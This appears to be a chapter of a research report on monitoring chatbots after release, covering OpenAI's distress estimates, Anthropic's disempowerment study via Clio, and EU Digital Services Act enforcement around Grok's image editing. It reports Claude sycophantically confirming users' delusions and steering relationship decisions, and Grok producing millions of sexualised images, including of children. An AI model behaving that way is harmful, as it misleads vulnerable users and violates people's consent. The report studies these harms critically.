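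## Monitoring after release: OpenAI's distress estimates and Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Published text shows some of what people did with a model's output. Their conversations with the model could show much more, but usually only the company that runs the chatbot has them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched their users' conversations for signs of harm and published some of the results. This monitoring comes too late to forecast the effects of the release it covers, but a company can use it to check old forecasts and make the next one.

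### Small shares of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or attachment, giving each sign as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages. Sam Altman said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

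| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, October 2025 | People a week, December 2026, if the share is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap because some people show more than one sign. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

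The last column is a guess, because OpenAI does not seem to have published newer prevalence estimates. Its May 2026 update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, reports improved test results but no new estimates. In April 2026, an article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026) still used the October figures and noted that they come mostly from text conversations.

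A weekly share also doesn't show how long people stay in that state. The 1.2 million people with signs of attachment could be the same people every week, which would suggest lasting dependence, or different people each week, about 62 million over a year, which would suggest a passing mood.

None of these figures estimates harm. Many people who tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans would have had those plans anyway, and the conversation may have helped some of them. To estimate a downstream effect, OpenAI would need to know how many people would have been in distress without the chatbot or with a different version.

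### Why rare cases are hard to count

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves alone. If *p* is the true share of users with a given sign, the share of flags that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

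If 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, show signs of suicidal planning, a detector with 90% sensitivity finds 1,350 of them. With 99.9% specificity, it also flags about 1,000 of the other 998,500 users, so about 57% of its flags are correct. With 99% specificity, it wrongly flags about 10,000 users, and only 12% of its flags are correct.

The difference between those two detectors can come from whether the company counts conversations or users. A detector might correctly pass 99.9% of harmless conversations. If its mistakes are independent, it will still wrongly flag about 1% of users who have ten harmless conversations a week, because each of them gives it ten chances to make a mistake.

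Even a detector that is usually wrong can give a good estimate of prevalence, as long as the company knows its error rates. The flagged share *f* is made up of real cases and false alarms, and solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example, the more specific detector flags 0.235% of users and the less specific one flags 1.13%, but the formula gives 0.15% for both.

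The detector's specificity is hard to measure precisely enough. If the company believes the specificity is 99.9% when it is really 99.8%, the same flagged share of 0.235% implies a true prevalence of only 0.04%. Checking the detector on 10,000 harmless users would not be enough, because it would produce about ten false alarms, which is consistent with a prevalence anywhere from 0.06% to 0.21%.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares its detector to a test for a rare disease. It says it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results. But it does not publish the detector's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the shares for false alarms. The true figures could therefore be several times lower than those published, or somewhat higher.

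Human reviewers can't check every flag either. Among 800 million users, the two detectors in the example would flag about 1.9 million and 9 million people a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the small group at OpenAI that reviews such messages cannot keep up.

### Test scores and live results for the October update

OpenAI published the estimates with results for its 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model. Its addendum on sensitive conversations compares the updated model with the August version on deliberately difficult prompts. A score of 0.9 means 90% of replies stayed within OpenAI's policy. The table compares the fall in failures on those prompts with the fall OpenAI estimates in live use.

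| Subject | August score | October score | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% | about 80% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% | 65% |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% | 65% for both self-harm rows together |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% | |

The test correctly predicted the direction of change each time, but it overstated the improvement in the first two rows and understated it for self-harm. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

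A difference in difficulty alone could produce the gap for emotional reliance. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 conversations on the subject are as hard as the test prompts. The old model fails in 100 of these and in 100 of the other 9,800. If the update reduces those failures to 5 and 35, they fall by 95% in the hard conversations but by 80% overall, from 200 to 40.

The choice of prompts could also have made the update look safer than it was. OpenAI built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. A new model with just as many weak spots in different places would score better on these tests without being any safer.

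OpenAI attributes the improvement in its live self-harm figure to both the new model and additional safeguards. It had also begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. A test of the new model alone would miss the effects of the safeguards and the rerouting.

OpenAI reports only a relative fall of 65% in undesired replies in live use, so outsiders can't tell whether they went from 10% to 3.5% of sensitive conversations or from 1% to 0.35%. Growth in use also offsets part of the gain. With 50% more users, as ChatGPT has now, a 65% fall in the rate leaves about 53% as many undesired replies as before.

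Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found a smaller improvement. They judged 39% to 52% fewer replies undesired than with GPT-4o, although that is a different baseline from the August version of GPT-5. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ on what a good reply is.

All these results describe what ChatGPT wrote. A reply that gives someone the number of a crisis line counts as a success whether or not they call it. People in the Oxford medical trial often failed to use correct advice, and someone in a crisis may find using it even harder. OpenAI also uses the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance. If a guide recommends something that doesn't help people, the test scores and the live results will still both improve.

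### How Anthropic groups conversations that nobody reads

In Anthropic's study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader kind of harm. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to believe false things, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. A transcript rarely shows whether this happened, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the features of a conversation that make disempowerment more likely.

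They used Clio, a system that Anthropic built so that its staff could study conversations without reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns the descriptions into lists of numbers and groups those that are similar.
3. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
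4. A language model looks at a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. Another check by a language model removes any summary that still contains private information.

Analysts see only the surviving summaries. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to repeat it after every release.

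Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could still extract private information from such summaries.

Sharma and colleagues used two models to measure how common disempowerment potential was. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because if a person rated a conversation mild, a model rating of none, mild or moderate would count as a match.

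### Rates by severity

The main sample contained 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 and covered only consumer accounts. The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | about 1 in 60 | about 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | about 1 in 70 | about 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
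| Distorted actions | about 1 in 47 | about 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In severe cases of the first kind, Claude confirmed people's beliefs that intelligence agencies were stalking them or that they had a divine identity. Sycophantic agreement was the most common cause, and outright invention was rare. In the second kind, Claude told people that their partner was toxic or told them to leave. In the third, it wrote complete messages for people to send to partners or relatives. Users mostly asked for these responses and seldom objected to them.

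About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. The overall rate could therefore fall simply because more programmers signed up.

The false-alarm problem also applies to severe cases here. If Opus wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,600 as severe, half the severe cases in the most common category would be errors. Agreement within one level can't rule out that error rate. Some errors are visible in the results. The classifier meant to find users who treated Claude as their master also flagged users who had told Claude to call them master. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not high-precision estimates.

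They also looked for signs that the potential had turned into real harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it. In 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it. The researchers regard these as lower bounds, since most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but at rates this low, false alarms could also make the estimates too high.

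### A rising trend with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to study change over a year, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

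The increase followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May, but it took place over several months, and a change in the model alone should have raised the rate faster. A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude.

The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed too. Suppose 1,000 people rate a conversation, 50 after a worrying one and 450 to complain about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the simple mistakes, only 775 people leave a rating, and the worrying share rises from 5% to 6.5% although the number of worrying conversations is the same.

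Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. A forecast based only on sycophancy tests would therefore have predicted fewer worrying conversations, but their share of rated conversations was growing. Fabricated references followed a similar pattern, but the evidence for worrying conversations is weaker because the growth could come entirely from changes in who leaves ratings.

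### Users liked the worrying conversations

For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This supports the suspicion raised by the GPT-4o update that a company can't rely on users' approval to detect this kind of harm.

Users rated conversations well below average when there were signs that they had adopted a value judgment or taken an action that was not really theirs. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as signs of harm, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. People who had adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

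These comparisons have no control group. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would correct the problem. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, which predicts which reply people would prefer. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each of these 32 times, and a standard preference model chose among the answers. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. The preference model therefore did little to discourage disempowerment, though it didn't reward it as strongly as users' ratings would.

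### From monitoring to the next forecast

Forecasters need monitoring to learn how often a subject comes up, which kinds of fault to look for, and whether an earlier forecast was right, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for unexpected problems when Anthropic launched new features, and they suggest that such findings can guide later tests. After its October study, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for all future models.

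Adding a test doesn't guarantee that later models will do better. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both came out after that change, but GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance more often in live traffic than GPT-5.2 had.

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast how many people with signs of heightened attachment will get an undesired reply each week:

$$\text{people affected} = \text{weekly users} \times \text{share attached} \times \text{chance of an undesired reply}$$

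If 0.15% of 1.2 billion users are attached to the model, that is 1.8 million people. Suppose, using invented failure rates, that the current model gives 2% of them an undesired reply and the candidate model gives 1%. The forecast then falls from 36,000 people to 18,000. But the 0.15% was measured with an older model, and a warmer candidate could raise it, since moderately warm models increased attachment in the steering trial. If the share doubled to 0.3%, the candidate would give 36,000 people an undesired reply, the same number as the current model, and twice as many people would be attached.

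### What happens outside the monitored conversations

Most monitoring examines one message or conversation at a time, but some dangers appear only across several. Someone might describe a grudge on Monday, then on Thursday ask an ordinary-sounding question about a person's routine. In its May 2026 update, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In tests where the warning signs were spread across conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes require OpenAI to keep sensitive information about individuals, at least temporarily, which Clio was designed to avoid.

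Each company also monitors only its own traffic, and often only part of it. Anthropic's two studies exclude business customers and apps that other companies build on its models, such as companion apps. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, never receive the conversations of people who run them on their own computers. If a stricter ChatGPT drove attached users to another product, OpenAI's figures would improve even if those people were worse off.

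Surveys can cover every product at once. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or other help with mental health. Among users in severe distress, almost half had. These shares are far larger than OpenAI's because they include everyday stress and cover more than one week. Researchers can also use surveys to ask about sleep, friendships and treatment, which appear in a transcript only if the user mentions them.

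### Access for outsiders

Tamkin and colleagues give four reasons why companies have published so little about how people use their models. Conversations are private, reading them can distress reviewers, there are too many to read, and the data could help competitors. A system like Clio reduces the first three problems but not the commercial one.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose types of data that governments could collect and combine, including how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents follow. Combining these data would help trace an incident in one company's app to another company's model.

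Companies already release some data voluntarily. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on Signals, a collection of aggregated figures on how people use individual ChatGPT plans. Sharma and colleagues published the prompts behind their ratings so that other companies could measure disempowerment the same way. An outside auditor could send the same prompts to several companies, have each run them on its own traffic, and collect only the counts. The counts would be useful only if each company also reported its detector's sensitivity and specificity and kept the detector unchanged between releases. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its definitions and methods are still changing.

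## A legal duty to assess in advance: the EU's Digital Services Act and Grok on X

AI companies mostly choose which effects to measure and what to publish. But the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest online services to assess their effects on society every year, and again before they launch certain new functions. Although the EU adopted the Act six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Act also covers AI systems built into the services it regulates, such as Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

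### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks" from the design of the service and its related systems, and from how people use it. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators, sorts these risks into four groups:

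- illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

Most of these are downstream effects. A company can't meet the duty just by testing what its system can do, because it must also consider how severe and how probable each effect is.

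A company must make this assessment at least once a year, and before it launches any new function that is likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks. The company sends its reports to the Commission and a national regulator, and later publishes them.

The rule on new functions is partly circular, because a company has to judge that a function is likely to have a critical impact before it has to assess that impact. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update of GPT-4o to be subtle, and a company with the same expectation could conclude in good faith that the rule did not require an assessment.

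### Grok's image editing on X

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and owns X. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) says that X has used Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to posts. In late December 2025, people began using a new feature to alter photographs of real people, and many asked Grok to undress women and children. They wrote their requests to Grok's public account, which posted the altered pictures where anyone could see them.

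*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group, separately estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

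| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. CCDH scaled up from its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count as 12,995 sexualised images, so

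$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.6 \text{ million} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}$$

With a sample this large, chance could shift the total by only about 1%. CCDH's figure for children, about 23,000 images, is less certain because it is scaled up from 101 images in the sample. Chance alone makes anything from 19,000 to 28,000 plausible.

CCDH's estimate depends more on its definition of a sexualized image than on sampling error. It counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's picture of himself. As Engadget reported in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH also did not look at the requests behind the images, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from invented ones. For the same reason, the 23,000 is not a count of images that a court would treat as child sexual abuse material. But if only a tenth of CCDH's total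 showed real people who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

### X's response and the Commission's case

On 8 January, X limited image creation to people who pay for premium features. On 14 January, according to The Independent, it added a block on putting real people in revealing clothing. The company said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private.

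The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the risks "seem to have materialised", exposing people in the EU to serious harm. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok's functions into the platform, and whether X sent it a separate assessment of those functions before deploying them. X could therefore be in breach for launching without an assessment, even if nobody can establish how much harm the assessment would have prevented.

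Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X was obliged to include it. X may still have sent a separate report about image editing, and it is for the Commission to establish whether it did.

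The case was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. The EU has already fined X €120 million under the Act, but for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US government is supporting X's court challenge to that fine.

### How much of this could X have predicted?

X could have found the fault in an afternoon by giving Grok photographs of a few consenting adults and asking it to undress them. Websites for making such images already existed, so the demand was also publicly known.

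The scale was much harder to foresee. If X had assumed that people would go on making images at the rate of the nine days before 31 December, and had correctly guessed that 41% would be sexualised images of women, it would have forecast about 128,000 such images, a fourteenth of the Times's estimate. The company's owner set off a burst of publicity that no test of the model could have revealed. But 128,000 sexualised images would have been reason enough not to launch, so a forecast that was far too low could still have led to the right decision.

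As with GPT-4o, a forecast based on what users liked, such as engagement, would have favoured the release. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images. Engagement was an even less suitable measure here because many of the people harmed were not using the feature.

### TikTok Lite

The Commission had enforced the same duty once before, and much faster. In spring 2024, TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Adults could earn points by watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, then exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The European Commission (2024) was concerned that this would encourage addictive behaviour, including among children who got past weak age checks.

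On 17 April, the Commission gave TikTok one day to produce the risk assessment it should have made before launch. TikTok did not, and on 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok soon suspended them itself, and on 5 August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* (2024) reports.

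The Commission could act within weeks, long before anyone could have measured addiction, because the assessment was missing. The case therefore provides no evidence about whether the rewards were addictive. It ended in a commitment, so the Commission never had to decide what an adequate assessment would have contained.

### What evidence would be enough

The Act does not set a standard of measurement. Its preamble says companies should rely on the best available information and scientific insights, and test their assumptions with the groups most affected. It suggests surveys, focus groups and round tables. The Act doesn't require an experiment, a numerical forecast or a later check of whether the forecast was right. The Board's annual report on systemic risks doesn't fill this gap, because it states that nothing in it is guidance on compliance and it doesn't endorse any company's practice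 as good.

The assessments that companies publish mostly describe risks. In extracts the Board quotes from 2025, Booking.com recognises a risk that "ill-intended users" may promote illegal products, and Temu says that traders outside the EU may not know European safety rules. Companies typically also list their controls and give a rating, such as X's "low", that is almost impossible to prove wrong. If X had instead predicted fewer than 1,000 sexualised images a week, anyone could have seen in January that the prediction was wrong.

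*From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, covers how companies assessed risks to elections and public debate. It found little sign that the companies had learned from their first round of reports. The groups want companies to publish measurable indicators so that outsiders can check whether safeguards work, and they want the Commission to explain which methods it expects.

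The Commission has begun to show what it considers an inadequate risk assessment. In December 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and probability of the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and had overlooked tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk also stayed largely unchanged across four annual reports. The finding comes close to a test of predictive validity because it compares what a company wrote with what then happened. Meta can still contest it.

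Outsiders can make such comparisons only if they can read the reports. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission was wrong to withhold one risk assessment under a general presumption of secrecy without examining the document.

An AI company could submit much stronger evidence than most of these reports contain. It could replay conversations to estimate how often a model behaves in a given way, and run month-long trials to measure some effects on people. The Act's wording does not require it to do either.

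### ChatGPT comes under the Act

Until 31 August 2026, the duty applied to chatbots only when they were part of a designated service, as Grok is part of X. On that date, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to be designated, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

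ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. But many of the effects that concern researchers, such as emotional reliance, arise in ordinary conversation, where ChatGPT may not search the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) reads the designation as covering only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) treats the question as open, noting that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions and that the chat function could count as a "related system".

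If OpenAI planned another update like the one of April 2025, the Commission would have to show three things to require an assessment before release: that chat is covered, that a change in the model's manner is a new "functionality", and that a critical impact was likely. The designation lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and this data may prove more useful than the company's own reports.

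### Rules written for AI developers

The EU and two American states also have rules specifically for developers of advanced models. They mostly concern sudden, severe harm.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main risks | Diffuse societal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Designated platforms and search engines | The four groups above | Yes |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it; the safety chapter is for the most advanced models | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Partly |
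| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Severe harm and critical safety incidents | No |

The EU code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with a separate law, the AI Act. Besides the four named risks, signatories must look for others, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These risks could include mass emotional reliance, but developers have considerable freedom to decide whether such a risk is serious enough to pursue.

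California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes almost all diffuse effects. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon. Three million sexualised images would not qualify, nor would a slow loss of skills among a hundred million people. New York's law takes a similar approach. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

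### Should assessment be mandatory?

The Grok case is a good argument for a legal duty. The women and children in the pictures were not choosing which chatbot to use, so X had little commercial reason to protect them. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A duty to assess gives someone inside the company the job of looking for such harms, and grounds to delay a launch. OpenAI's testers had no comparable authority when they said the GPT-4o update felt off. The duty also creates a dated record of what the company expected.

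Assessment costs money, and the Act limits this burden by exempting services with fewer than 45 million users. The exemption also covers a companion app with five million users who are very attached to it.

Delaying a release can also cause harm. Suppose a chatbot gives 36,000 people a harmful reply each week, and an update would halve that number. If the company ran a four-week trial before releasing the update, 72,000 more people would get a harmful reply. Read literally, the Act could require an assessment even for this update, because a large reduction in a risk is also a critical impact on it. A sensible regulator would let companies release urgent fixes first and assess them afterwards.

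The most serious objection is that nobody has shown that forecasts of diffuse effects are accurate. A company required to make a forecast that no one can check may write whatever is easiest to defend, and a "low risk" rating can then reassure people without justification. A ban requires no forecast, so it avoids this problem for a harm as specific as undressing people in photographs. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. But legislators can't ban sycophancy or emotional reliance in the same way, since both are matters of degree.

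For effects like these, the Commission could accept less certain forecasts and ask for more follow-up. Companies already report every year, so each report could begin by comparing last year's numerical forecasts with what happened. A company that admitted it could not predict an effect would still have to say how it planned to measure that effect.
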